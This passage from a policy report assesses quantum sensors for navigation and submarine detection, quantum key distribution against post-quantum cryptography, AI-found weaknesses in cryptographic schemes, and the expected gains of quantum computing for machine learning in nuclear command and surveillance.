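The equipment is also getting easier to install. Seapower Magazine's *Northrop Grumman’s Lumberjack Proves Quantum-Enabled Flight Capabilities* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ flew magnetic navigation on a drone one month after deciding to try it. That speed is stronger evidence of how easily the sensor fits on a drone than of how accurately it navigates.

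### Separating the Earth's field from the aircraft's

A magnetometer in an aircraft measures the sum of the Earth's main field, the local variation from the rocks, disturbances from space and the aircraft's own magnetism. The aircraft can contribute 100 to 1,000 times as much as the rocks. In Q-CTRL's van, interference reached 30,000 nanotesla, while the natural variation along the route was about 600.

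Engineers usually start with the Tolles-Lawson model, which dates from 1950. Hager, Nebendahl and colleagues (2026), in *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration*, explain how it divides the aircraft's field into three parts:

- Permanent magnetism in parts such as steel bolts, which stays fixed relative to the airframe.
- Induced magnetism, which the Earth's field creates in the metal and which changes as the aircraft turns.
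- Eddy currents, which flow in the metal while the field through it is changing.

Their version has 18 coefficients, which software estimates from the readings. The separation works because the aircraft's field changes mainly with its orientation, while the signal from the rocks changes with the aircraft's position.

A Kalman filter, a standard statistical method for updating estimates, can estimate the position and the coefficients together. It predicts the next reading from the inertial position, the map and the current coefficients, then compares it with the actual reading and adjusts each estimate according to how uncertain it is. If the filter predicts 50,030 nanotesla and the sensor reads 50,042, the estimated position or the coefficients may be wrong. One reading is not enough to tell which is wrong, but after many kilometres usually only one explanation fits all the readings.

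Q-CTRL's software also estimates the vehicle's magnetism and position together. Muradoğlu and colleagues describe a physics-based adaptive filter that starts without training data, and they contrast it with "data-driven" methods that need calibration flights. They do not describe a neural network. However, a company announcement in Earth Imaging Journal, *DARPA Selects Q-CTRL to Develop Next-Generation Quantum Sensors for Navigation*, calls the noise removal "AI-driven" and claims an advantage of up to 111 times, more than double the highest figure in the paper. Only the company's marketing supports counting this trial as evidence that quantum sensors need machine learning.

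Machine learning could fill gaps in the physical model. The model treats the aircraft as a rigid object, so it leaves out interference from moving control surfaces and from electrical equipment that switches on and off. *Physics Aware Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adaptive Kalman filters can handle such interference poorly when its effects do not simply add together.

Hager and colleagues at Airbus and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology added a neural network with five neurons in its hidden layer to predict what the physical model had missed. The Kalman filter trained the network during the flight while estimating its other variables. They tested the method on recordings from an 87-minute flight with several magnetometers on board. For the noisiest magnetometer, the typical position error fell from 107 metres to 51 metres. Starting with coefficients from an earlier run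 reduced it to 48 metres, but that run used the same flight, so this figure probably understates the error.

The physical model removed thousands of nanotesla of interference, and the network removed a few hundred. Larger networks did not consistently improve the position estimate, perhaps because they began to remove the signal from the rocks as well. The magnetometer's location mattered even more than the network, since the quietest one inside the aircraft gave an error of 14 metres with the same software. The inertial system alone was only 422 metres off at the end of the flight, compared with 19 kilometres in Q-CTRL's first test, which is another reason to be wary of comparing ratios between trials.

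### Gravity navigation at sea

Satellite navigation signals do not reach a submerged submarine. Gravity varies from place to place much as magnetism does, and satellites have mapped it over the oceans more completely. In March 2026, Q-CTRL tested an atom interferometer in the passenger cabin of a 29-metre ship off north-eastern Australia. Everitt, White and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying*, report the results for one 83-kilometre stretch, which took about six hours. (GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation systems such as GPS.)

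The inertial system alone drifted 26 kilometres and showed the ship running aground. With gravity corrections, the error stayed at around one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) for the first 70 kilometres and rose to about 4 kilometres at the end. The researchers calculated these positions afterwards from recorded data. Their inertial unit had the same accuracy specifications as the one in the earlier flights, but here they call it "navigation-grade", a lower class than the "strategic-grade" in the flight paper's title.

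Gravity readings at sea need a great deal of processing. The sensor picked out features of 15 to 40 milligals (a milligal is about a millionth of normal gravity), while the ship's vertical acceleration was typically about 5,900 milligals even in fairly calm water. The software can average most of this out because a ship that rises soon falls again. A ship sailing east also measures slightly weaker gravity because it is moving with the Earth's rotation. An error of one metre a second in its estimated eastward speed changes the reading by about 14 milligals, as much as many of the features on the map. The software's filter therefore has to estimate speed, position and sensor errors together. It uses statistics and physics to do this, and Everitt and colleagues describe no machine learning.

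The atomic measurements did improve the results. With the same processing but only the ordinary sensors, the gravity readings were off by about 570 milligals overall and varied widely from one trip to the next. In a 56-hour test on land, adding the atomic measurements reduced long-term drift about 70-fold.

However, the comparison sensor was an ordinary accelerometer, and purpose-built gravimeters are much better. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the best of these still give more precise readings than their quantum device. In 1998 and 1999, the US Navy used conventional gravity sensors to navigate the submarine USS Memphis for four days without a satellite fix, though the size of the errors is secret. Whether the quantum device's low drift gives it an advantage after several weeks at sea is still untested.

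A better map might help more than a better sensor. The satellite map mostly shows features many kilometres across, while the quantum gravimeter detected some only 300 metres wide.

### Clocks and a sensor in orbit

*Royal Navy Trials Quantum Clock* (Marine Technology News, 2026) describes trials in which two cold-atom clocks gave a Saab radar the time it would normally get from satellites. When testers then simulated jamming and false signals, the operators could see that someone had tampered with the timestamps. One of these clocks had already spent three days at sea. The Royal Navy has also tried a different type, an optical clock, on its uncrewed submarine Excalibur, according to Shephard's *Quantum sensing gathers pace as navies eye undersea advantage*. For NC3, recognising false time signals could be as useful as extra precision, because it would warn operators that their sensor data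 are no longer synchronised.

DIU announced in *Advancing Quantum Sensing for the DoD* (2025) that a quantum inertial sensor would fly on the X-37B, an uncrewed US military spaceplane. Albon (2025) reported in *Space Force launches X-37B carrying quantum and comms experiments* that the spaceplane took off in August 2025. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any results from the sensor.

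### How far away a magnetometer can detect a submarine

From a distance, a submarine's magnetic field resembles that of a bar magnet, which physicists call a dipole. On the magnet's axis, the strength of the field is

B = μ₀m/(2πr³)

where r is the distance in metres, m is the magnetic moment (a measure of the magnet's strength) and μ₀ is a constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷. For an illustrative moment of 100,000 A·m², this simplifies to B = 0.02/r³ tesla. The field is then 160 picotesla (trillionths of a tesla) at 500 metres and 20 picotesla at 1 kilometre. At 10 kilometres it is 20 femtotesla, a thousand times weaker than at 1 kilometre.

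The illustrative magnetic moment is plausible. Rand's (2023) University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, *Schrodinger's Technology Is Here and Not*, cites an estimate of about 10 million A·m² for an untreated submarine 100 metres long. Navies demagnetise their submarines, and Rand assumes this removes 99 per cent of the signature, which would leave 100,000 A·m².

Because a submarine's magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive has at most ten times the range. Navies already hunt submarines with helium magnetometers, and commercial magnetometers of this type have a noise level of 0.3 to 1 picotesla for a reading of about a second. These also measure atoms, so quantum sensing of submarines is not entirely new. Q-CTRL's magnetometer has a noise level below 0.08 picotesla, around 12 times lower than the upper helium figure, which would extend the range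 by a factor of 2.3 at best.

Natural noise usually prevents even this gain. Rand puts the changing part of the sea's magnetic background at 1 to 100 nanotesla, which is 50 to 5,000 times the illustrative submarine's field at one kilometre. Software can subtract much of this noise by using a second sensor nearby, which records roughly the same background. Suppose 10 picotesla of noise remain and operators require a signal ten times stronger to limit false alarms. They could then detect the submarine at about 585 metres, whether the sensor's own noise was one picotesla or one femtotesla.

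The same law limits what AI can add. If machine learning removed nine-tenths of the remaining noise and the sensor's own noise were negligible, the range would rise from 585 metres to about 1.26 kilometres. That would help an aircraft check a suspected position, but it would not reveal a submarine in the open ocean. The submarine can also dive to 240 metres or deeper, which uses up part of the range of any sensor above the surface.

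Rand's estimates of detection range depend heavily on the type of sensor. For a demagnetised US Columbia-class submarine, the estimated range is about 200 metres with a helium magnetometer and 1,800 metres with a SQUID, a superconducting sensor that has to be kept extremely cold. The most sensitive laboratory type would reach 3,800 metres but works only in a narrow range of conditions. CAE, which makes the US Navy's detector, claims 1,200 metres without specifying the target. With the illustrative magnetic moment and Rand's safety margin, the helium sensor would reach about 1,260 metres if its own noise were the only noise. Rand's estimate of 200 metres is lower mostly because it assumes a much weaker magnetic signature. Outsiders cannot check either assumed signature because navies keep the real figures secret.

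### Claims that the oceans will become transparent

In *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Matisek, Schweiker and Bazilian argue that the first country to put quantum technologies into military use will eliminate the advantage of submarines and stealth aircraft. Their examples include Chinese experiments with magnetometers on drones, Royal Navy tests on small submerged objects and British gravity sensors that have detected tunnels. They give no detection ranges or false alarm rates for any of these.

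Their near-term forecast is much more modest. They expect better navigation, more persistent searches and better cueing (telling other sensors where to look). They also call quantum sensing a "force multiplier" and expect it to work alongside sonar and other conventional sensors, with machine learning filtering the results. This is more plausible than the claim about eliminating the submarine's advantage, because a faint magnetic reading could help confirm a doubtful sonar contact even if it meant little by itself.

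Rand concludes that quantum sensing will bring "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary" improvements over about ten years. Even with a range of 10 kilometres, the longest that Rand considers realistic, watching all the oceans would take about a million buoys. Rand also cites a proposal to entangle sensors, which might reduce background noise by 25 per cent. Under the cube law, that would increase the range by only about 10 per cent.

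Trials since 2023 have weakened Rand's objection that quantum sensors might not work well outside the laboratory. Q-CTRL's sensors worked in a cargo bay and on gravel roads, and each magnetometer weighs about 70 grams, light enough for a small drone. The rest of Rand's argument still holds, because more robust equipment does not change the cube law. Many cheap sensors could still be useful in a narrow strait, where each has to cover only a short distance. Interference also remains a serious problem. ExecutiveGov reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said even minor electromagnetic interference can affect quantum sensors.

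Success in navigation does not show that the same magnetometer can find submarines. A navigator can compare a long series of readings with a map of expected values, while a submarine hunter is looking for a brief signal in an unknown place. Hager and colleagues set their filter to allow for about 3 nanotesla of measurement noise, which caused no great difficulty for navigation but is more than 150 times the illustrative submarine's field at one kilometre. The comparison is rough because hunters can filter out slow changes, but the gap is very large.

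Gravity sensors would have little signal to detect, because a submerged submarine weighs almost the same as the water it displaces and so barely changes the local gravity from a distance. The remaining signal comes from the uneven distribution of weight inside the submarine, and it fades quickly with distance. Rand cites a calculation that a hypothetical 100-qubit gravity sensor could detect a submarine at about 200 metres. Such a sensor would be hard to fool because demagnetising a submarine does not change its mass. However, current gravimeters at sea average their readings over minutes, and a submarine moving at 5 knots travels about 770 metres in five minutes.

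### Quantum radar

One design for a quantum radar creates entangled pairs of photons, sends one of each pair towards the target and keeps the other. The trip destroys the entanglement, but a returning photon still matches its stored partner more closely than a stray photon would. Comparing returning photons with the stored ones helps separate the echo from the background.

In theory, the best possible gain from quantum radar is about the same as quadrupling the transmitter's power. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so this would extend the range by only 41 per cent (4^(1/4) ≈ 1.41). The gain also applies only to very faint transmissions, and an ordinary radar can transmit more strongly instead. For a target 100 kilometres away, the quantum radar would have to store each partner photon for two-thirds of a millisecond without losing it. A stealth aircraft absorbs or deflects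 most of the radar energy that reaches it, so most of the photons that hit it would never return to be compared with their partners.

CSIS is also sceptical of quantum radar, even though it expects quantum sensing as a whole to undermine stealth. It cites limited range, lost photons and atmospheric interference, and expects quantum radar to supplement conventional radar in a few situations. The Defense Science Board saw no improvement over existing equipment. Rand considers a related idea, using quantum techniques to sharpen satellite radar images of submarine wakes, but finds the technology too immature for anyone to estimate its resolution. Slow, deep submarines leave almost no wake, so even a very good image might show nothing.

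### What AI adds, and how submarines could benefit

In the Q-CTRL trials, the quantum sensors supplied measurements that ordinary sensors could not, and software made those measurements usable. That software was mostly physics and statistics rather than machine learning. Machine learning made its clearest measured contribution when it halved the error for Airbus's noisiest magnetometer. These results support a limited version of the claim that quantum sensors and AI strengthen each other, because the sensors need heavy processing and a neural network can improve that processing when interference is bad.

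Machine learning might contribute more to submarine detection, where there is no map to match and the software has to distinguish a hull from waves, wrecks and magnetic rocks. It would need magnetic recordings of real submarines at known distances, preferably including the adversary's newest ones. Navies have few such recordings, just as they have few recordings of submarine sounds. A useful test would run a standard filter and a neural network on the same magnetic recordings and compare their detection ranges at the same false alarm rate.

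For now, quantum sensors may do more to help missile submarines hide than to expose them. A submarine's inertial system drifts, and correcting it with a satellite fix means raising an antenna to the surface, where radar or cameras might detect it. Active sonar can measure position against the seabed, but others can hear it. Matching gravity measurements to a map gives off no signal. The US Navy was looking for ways to use this method to make its missile submarines less dependent on GPS as early as 2009, and the Royal Navy supported Q-CTRL's trial at sea. A submarine that navigated this way could stay deep for longer, though it would still need a way to receive orders.

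## Demonstrations of quantum links and the threat to encrypted command messages

A submarine that stays deep still has to receive its orders, and its crew has to know they are genuine. A large quantum computer would break some of the cryptography that can authenticate those orders, and quantum links could replace part of it. In 2026, before any such computer existed, new weaknesses in cryptography came from AI.

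### What a command message needs

A launch order must arrive, and it must be authentic, meaning that it comes unaltered from someone with the authority to send it. It should also stay secret, but for the order itself this matters least, because a forged order might start a war, whereas reading a real one would give an enemy some minutes of warning. Secrecy matters more for war plans, submarine positions and reports on the condition of the forces.

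Encryption only keeps a message secret. To show that the message is authentic, the sender attaches a code or digital signature calculated from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it. Neither encryption nor authentication helps deliver the message.

In symmetric cryptography, both ends hold the same secret key, which someone has to deliver beforehand. A separate key for each pair of sites in a network of 1,000 would require 499,500 keys. Public-key cryptography avoids these deliveries because each site publishes one key and keeps a matching private one, which lets two sites agree on a shared secret over an open line.

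Governments keep the details of how they verify launch orders secret, but US missile crews check the orders against codes locked in safes. A military that can deliver codes to every crew by hand has little need for public-key cryptography for the order itself. The many supporting systems, which share networks with conventional forces, probably rely on public-key cryptography much more, for example to verify software updates and log staff in.

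### What a quantum computer would break

RSA, a widely used public-key system, relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could recover them quickly by finding a repeating pattern. For instance, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves the repeating remainders 2, 4, 8 and 1. This pattern has length four, so 2 is raised to half that length, giving 2² − 1 = 3 and 2² + 1 = 5, the factors of 15. For the 617-digit numbers in common use, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on many powers in superposition and make the answers that do not fit the pattern cancel out. A related method would break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common public-key system.

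Good symmetric ciphers have no known pattern of this kind. The best general quantum method, Grover's algorithm, reduces the number of steps needed to find the key to roughly its square root. A 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. A 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10²² years at a billion steps a second. Doubling the key length therefore restores the protection, and the standard symmetric cipher, AES, already comes in a 256-bit version.

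Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to run Shor's algorithm on real keys. Krelina (2025), in *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, reported that the leading type of machine had hundreds of reliable qubits. In the same year, the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take just under a million imperfect qubits working for less than a week. In 2019, he and a colleague had estimated 20 million qubits working for eight hours. Most of the reduction in qubits came from better algorithms and error correction, not better hardware.

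In 2024 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, asked 32 specialists how likely it was that a code-breaking quantum computer would exist within ten years. Their average estimate was between 19 and 34 per cent, depending on how the surveyors interpreted the answers. Those estimates predate the AI advances of 2026 and may well be too low now.

Official deadlines have also moved earlier, though they include a safety margin and are not forecasts. Google aims to replace its vulnerable encryption by 2029. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that 2035 remains the deadline for the whole transition, but that the most important systems must switch by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for signatures. Their account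 is more detailed, and Otto may have given only the earliest date.

### Collecting messages now to read later

An adversary can collect encrypted messages before it has a quantum computer able to decrypt them. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's classified networks and spies on foreign ones, warns that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt when they can.

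The danger from quantum computers depends on how long a message must stay secret. Suppose a laboratory sends a warhead design in 2028 that must stay secret for 25 years, and relies on RSA to exchange the key. If a rival has recorded the traffic and gets a suitable quantum computer in 2036, it can read the design 17 years before the secrecy period ends. A launch order sent on the same day would have lost nearly all its value within hours, but old orders could still reveal procedures, and old patrol reports could show where submarines tend to hide.

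Governments can replace signatures later than encryption without exposing old messages, because nobody can use a quantum computer built in 2036 to forge an order in 2028. The exception is equipment that stays in service for decades and cannot accept a new signature scheme. The NSA warns that buying such equipment now could create lasting weaknesses and force costly replacements. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

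### How quantum key distribution works

Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed the best-known form of quantum key distribution (QKD) in 1984. It produces a shared key in five steps:

1. The sender transmits single photons. Each carries a random 0 or 1 in its polarisation, using one of two settings, upright or diagonal, which the sender also picks at random.
2. The receiver measures each photon with a randomly chosen setting. If the settings match, the result is the sender's bit. If they differ, it is a coin toss.
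3. Over an ordinary channel, the two compare settings but not results, and discard the roughly half of the photons for which the settings differed.
4. They reveal a sample of the remaining bits and count the disagreements. An eavesdropper who measured every photon and sent on a replacement would cause errors in about a quarter of the sample. The chance that 50 sample bits would show no error is less than one in a million (0.75⁵⁰).
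5. If there are few errors, they correct them and compress the remaining bits into a shorter key, which removes whatever an eavesdropper could have learned. If there are too many, they discard everything and start again.

The comparison in step 3 is safe only if each side knows whom it is talking to. Otherwise an impostor between them could set up a separate key with each. QKD therefore needs external authentication, using either a secret the two sides already share or digital signatures.

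### Distances and relay stations

Good optical fibre absorbs or scatters about 99 per cent of photons over 100 kilometres. Over 500 kilometres only one in ten billion survives, so a source sending a billion photons a second would deliver one every ten seconds. Ordinary networks amplify fading signals along the way, but an amplifier cannot copy an unknown quantum state.

In 2023 Chinese physicists distributed a key over 1,002 kilometres of fibre, using a design in which both ends send light to a station in the middle. The station does not need to be trustworthy, because its measurements do not reveal the key. But the rate was 0.0034 bits a second, so one 256-bit key would take about 21 hours.

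Working quantum networks divide the route into short links joined by trusted relays. A relay shares a separate key with each of its neighbours and uses these keys to pass the final key along, so it briefly holds the final key in readable form. China's line between Beijing and Shanghai is about 2,000 kilometres long and has 32 relays. If each relay had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being under enemy control in a given year, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that at least one was.

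Photons travel much further through space than through glass. The Chinese satellite Micius, launched in 2016, supplied a shared key to ground stations in China and Austria, 7,600 kilometres apart. The satellite held the key, so it was a trusted relay too. It later sent entangled photons to two Chinese stations 1,120 kilometres apart, which let them form a key that the satellite did not hold. That experiment produced 0.12 bits of key a second, a rate at which a 256-bit key would take 36 minutes, or about seven five-minute passes.

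Krelina considers China and the European Union the leaders in early deployment of quantum links. By 2021 China had joined its fibre lines and satellite links into a network spanning 4,600 kilometres. The EU's project, EuroQCI, involves all 27 member states and is meant to combine national fibre networks with satellites. Neither China nor the EU has publicly demonstrated quantum links in nuclear command.

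### Why officials prefer post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography replaces the mathematical problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with others that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

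| | Quantum key distribution | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of security | Physics, if the equipment works as designed | Mathematical problems with no known fast solution |
| Can show who sent a message | No | Yes |
| Equipment | Photon sources, detectors and special links | Software on most existing computers |
| Long distances | Trusted relays or satellites | Any data network |

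The NSA does not recommend QKD for national security systems because it does not authenticate the sender, needs special hardware that is hard to upgrade, uses relays that add cost and insider risk, and depends in practice on engineering that is difficult to verify. QKD also makes denial of service easier, because anyone who disturbs the photons can stop the key exchange. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also does not endorse QKD for government or military use. In 2024 the French, German, Dutch and Swedish authorities gave priority to post-quantum cryptography and saw only niche uses for QKD.

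These objections are strong, especially for nuclear forces, since a submerged submarine or a bomber in flight cannot connect to a fibre. The case for QKD is that a mathematical discovery cannot break it. Krelina suggests it as a supplement where users need very high assurance. If two fixed command centres combined a QKD key with a post-quantum key, an eavesdropper would have to defeat both to read their messages. The operators would need a rule for what to do when the quantum link failed, because otherwise the extra security could stop an order from getting through.

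Post-quantum signatures have their own drawback, which is their length. The strongest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 4,627 bytes. A very-low-frequency radio link to a submarine, at an assumed 300 bits a second, would take about two minutes to send one. A 128-bit symmetric authentication code would take less than half a second, which is another reason to keep delivering secret keys by hand.

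### What AI found in 2026

HAWK was a candidate for another US post-quantum signature standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher, found an attack that significantly weakened the scheme. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), explains that the attack roughly halved HAWK's bits of security. Breaking a 128-bit scheme would then take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Larger keys could restore the security but would remove the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day, 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

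How much credit the model deserves is debatable. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that two Dutch researchers had already come within what one of them called a modest step of the attack, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, thinks finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. His view gives the humans fair credit, but it is not very reassuring about security, because the literature may contain many other attacks that lack only a last step.

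The model's other result, on AES, was much weaker. It modestly improved an attack on a seven-round version of the cipher, which normally has at least ten. Even that attack would require the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take about 10¹⁵ years at a billion a second. According to Cryptography Engineering, symmetric ciphers will probably hold up better than public-key systems because their designers can make them as messy as they like, while public-key systems need a tidy mathematical structure that may conceal a shortcut.

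On 30 November Anthropic published results on the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of outside cryptographers assessed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new attack needs a large quantum computer and would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the weakest versions of the standards. But it shows that enlarging the lattices in one particular way would add less security than experts had believed. The panel expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will ever threaten the standards in practice. It recommends continuing the transition to the new standards, since a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems.

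Two days later, in a more serious announcement, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the algorithms. In separate guidance, the NSA told operators to look for several methods, including common 256-bit elliptic curves. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, took this as a hint, and later heard from a source he considered reliable that one of those curves, P-256, was "broken". He stressed that cryptographers use the word for anything weaker than expected, even if nobody can exploit it.

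On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods, but moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. NIST (2026) had also said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, though Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement seemed to refer only to the published lattice work.

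The direct exposure for nuclear command is probably small. Matishak and Martin note that the US government does not approve any of the flagged methods for national security systems. But the NSA would be unlikely to tell operators to search for these methods if it were sure that none remained.

### Whether quantum computers are still the main threat

A sufficiently large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography outright. No disclosed AI finding has done that, so in that sense the quantum computer is still the greater known danger. But AI is harder to plan for. Building such a computer takes years and a great deal of equipment, so rivals might see it coming, whereas AI could find a mathematical shortcut in a few days of computing with no outward sign. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found had always existed, so another country may have already found them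 and kept quiet.

AI could also help quantum computers break encryption sooner. Gidney's twentyfold reduction came largely from better methods, and AI models are now good at improving methods. Anthropic's lattice attack is an algorithm for a quantum computer. Here AI multiplies the value of quantum hardware, which is the reverse of the usual claim.

Post-quantum cryptography is also exposed to AI because it depends on fairly new mathematics. For this reason, the NSA's advice initially surprised Schneier. CIRG proposes combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and building systems that let operators replace the cryptography quickly. But Soghoian warns that a rushed migration can take down important systems. In NC3, a faulty update could make the command network reject a valid order, which would be as serious a failure as accepting a forged one.

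### Jamming, destruction and network defence

Encryption does not protect a link from jamming or from physical destruction, such as a severed cable or a destroyed transmitter. A quantum link is more fragile than an ordinary one because it relies on very faint light. If another route existed, the two ends could use stored keys to keep exchanging encrypted messages over it for a while.

AI might help to find that route. Software could be trained to recognise congestion, jamming and failing equipment, estimate which links still work and redirect traffic within seconds. This would be most useful for large volumes of data, such as radar tracks and video conferences. A launch order is short enough to send over every link at once. If three links each had an independent 60 per cent chance of working, sending the order over all of them would succeed 93.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³). Software that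 identified the working links perfectly would do no better, because it would also fail whenever all three were down. General Neuman's proposal that AI should pick the best path for the president's order therefore makes sense mainly if sending it over a compromised link would do harm, for example by revealing a submarine's communications schedule.

Intrusion detection, which General Davis's command already uses, also faces the problem of rare events. Suppose a network carries ten million connections a day, ten of them hostile, and the software catches nine of those while flagging 0.01 per cent of the harmless ones. Engineers would receive about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them real. That is still far better than searching ten million connections, provided a person or another program can sort the alerts. Letting the software cut off suspicious connections automatically would be faster, but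 on a nuclear network one of the thousand daily false alarms could block a genuine order.

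## Proofs and benchmarks: why quantum computing is expected to assist AI

A quantum computer could break RSA because factoring large numbers can be reduced to finding a hidden repeating pattern. Nobody has found a comparable pattern in satellite pictures or sonar recordings, which is one reason to expect quantum computers to help with particular steps of machine learning rather than replace it. The evidence comes mainly from mathematical proofs and benchmarks. A proof shows how many steps an algorithm needs if certain conditions hold, but not whether real surveillance data meet those conditions. Benchmarks test working models, but the quantum models tested so far have been very small.

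### Four pairings of data and algorithms

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) sorts the ways of combining quantum technology with AI by whether the data and the algorithm are quantum or classical (ordinary). *Entangled Frontiers* (Wenting He, 2026) describes the four pairings and assesses how mature each one is. All four have a possible use in nuclear surveillance.

| Data | Algorithm | Example in nuclear surveillance | Maturity |
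|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Classical | A neural network searches satellite pictures for missile sites | In use |
| Quantum | Classical | A neural network removes an aircraft's interference from a quantum magnetometer's readings | Emerging |
| Classical | Quantum | A quantum computer classifies radar pictures that may show a launcher | Emerging |
| Quantum | Quantum | Quantum sensors send their states, unmeasured, to a quantum computer that looks for a submarine | Long-term |

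Wenting He describes turning quantum data into classical data as complex and expensive. That is true of reading out the state of a large quantum computer, but much less so of a magnetometer, which outputs ordinary numbers, so navigation systems that pair quantum sensors with classical software have already flown. Running a quantum algorithm on classical data is harder because the data must be converted into quantum form and the result converted back. An all-quantum system would avoid both conversions, but it would need quantum memories and links that do not yet exist.

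Krelina makes a related argument under the name "quantum + X", where X is another technology. Quantum devices are unlikely to create new classes of weapons by themselves, so their military importance will come from improving existing systems. "Quantum + space" includes secure satellite links, and "quantum + autonomy" includes drones that navigate without GPS. In "quantum + AI", quantum sensors and quantum optimisation would speed up learning and improve pattern recognition. Operators might hardly notice the change, because engineers would replace a clock or a receiver with a better "black box".

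The black-box argument fits sensors and clocks well but quantum computers less well, because programmers would have to write new algorithms, convert the data and repeat each run many times to read the answer.

### Where a speed-up could come from

Researchers have proposed four main sources of quantum speed-up for machine learning.

| Task | Possible use | Best-known gain | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
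| Search | Matching a radar echo to an archive | Square root of the number of queries | The computer can check all the items in superposition |
| Linear algebra | Training a simple classifier | Exponential in some cases | Data load quickly, the equations are well behaved, and a summary of the answer is enough |
| Sampling | Generating simulated sensor data | Exponential for some specially built problems | Widely believed but unproven limits on classical computers |
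| Optimisation | Scheduling satellites | Square root for exhaustive search, with no general proof of more | The problem has no structure that better classical methods could use |

The linear algebra case shows how much the assumptions matter. Training some classifiers comes down to solving a set of equations, Ax = b, where A and b come from the data and x holds the classifier's weights. The best-known quantum method is HHL (named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, who invented it). If most entries in A are zero and small errors in the data cause only small errors in the answer, HHL's running time can grow with the logarithm of the number of equations, which is about 20 in base 2 for a million equations.

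However, HHL outputs the million weights as the amplitudes of a quantum state on 20 qubits, and measuring those qubits gives only 20 ordinary bits per run. Reading out every weight would take at least about a million runs, which would cancel the gain. HHL therefore helps only when the user wants something like a single score. Even estimating a single probability near one half with a typical error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 runs.

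### Searching a trillion items

Grover's algorithm starts with every item at the same amplitude, the number whose square gives the chance of measuring that item. A query flips the sign of the target's amplitude, and the computer then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. With four items, each amplitude starts at 0.5. Flipping the target's amplitude to −0.5 lowers the average to 0.25. The reflection then changes the target's amplitude to 1 and the other three to 0, so one query finds the target with certainty.

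Searching N items takes about (π/4)√N rounds of one query each, so searching a trillion (10¹²) items takes about 785,000 queries. A classical computer checking the items one by one would need half a trillion on average. No quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list fundamentally faster.

Quantum search, however, requires the computer to query the items in superposition. When guessing an encryption key, it can generate every possible key from a formula. A trillion image chips from a satellite archive have no such formula, so the computer has to load them first, which takes about 10¹² steps. A classical computer could check each chip while reading it and finish without any quantum search.

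Loading the archive once would spread that work across many searches, but it would require a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which lets a computer look up many stored items in superposition. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that a QRAM needs so much error correction and control that the classical processors running it could often solve the problem themselves. A classical computer could also build an index once and reuse it for every search. If the items have a natural order, the index lets it find one among a trillion in about 40 steps.

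Quantum operations are also slow. A round of error correction takes about a microsecond on superconducting machines and about a millisecond on neutral-atom machines, according to *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025). Suppose checking one chip takes 1,000 sequential operations and each quantum operation lasts ten rounds. With the data already loaded, the 785,000 queries would take 2.2 hours on a superconducting machine and 91 days on a neutral-atom one. A classical processor doing a billion operations a second would need almost six days on average, but a thousand of them would need about eight minutes. Quantum computers share this work less efficiently, so a thousand of them would be only about 32 times as fast as one.

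### Barren plateaus and classical algorithms that caught up

Many proposals for present-day machines avoid these long calculations by using variational models, which are short quantum circuits with adjustable settings. A classical computer measures the circuit's output, estimates which way to adjust each setting and repeats the process, much as it would to train a neural network.

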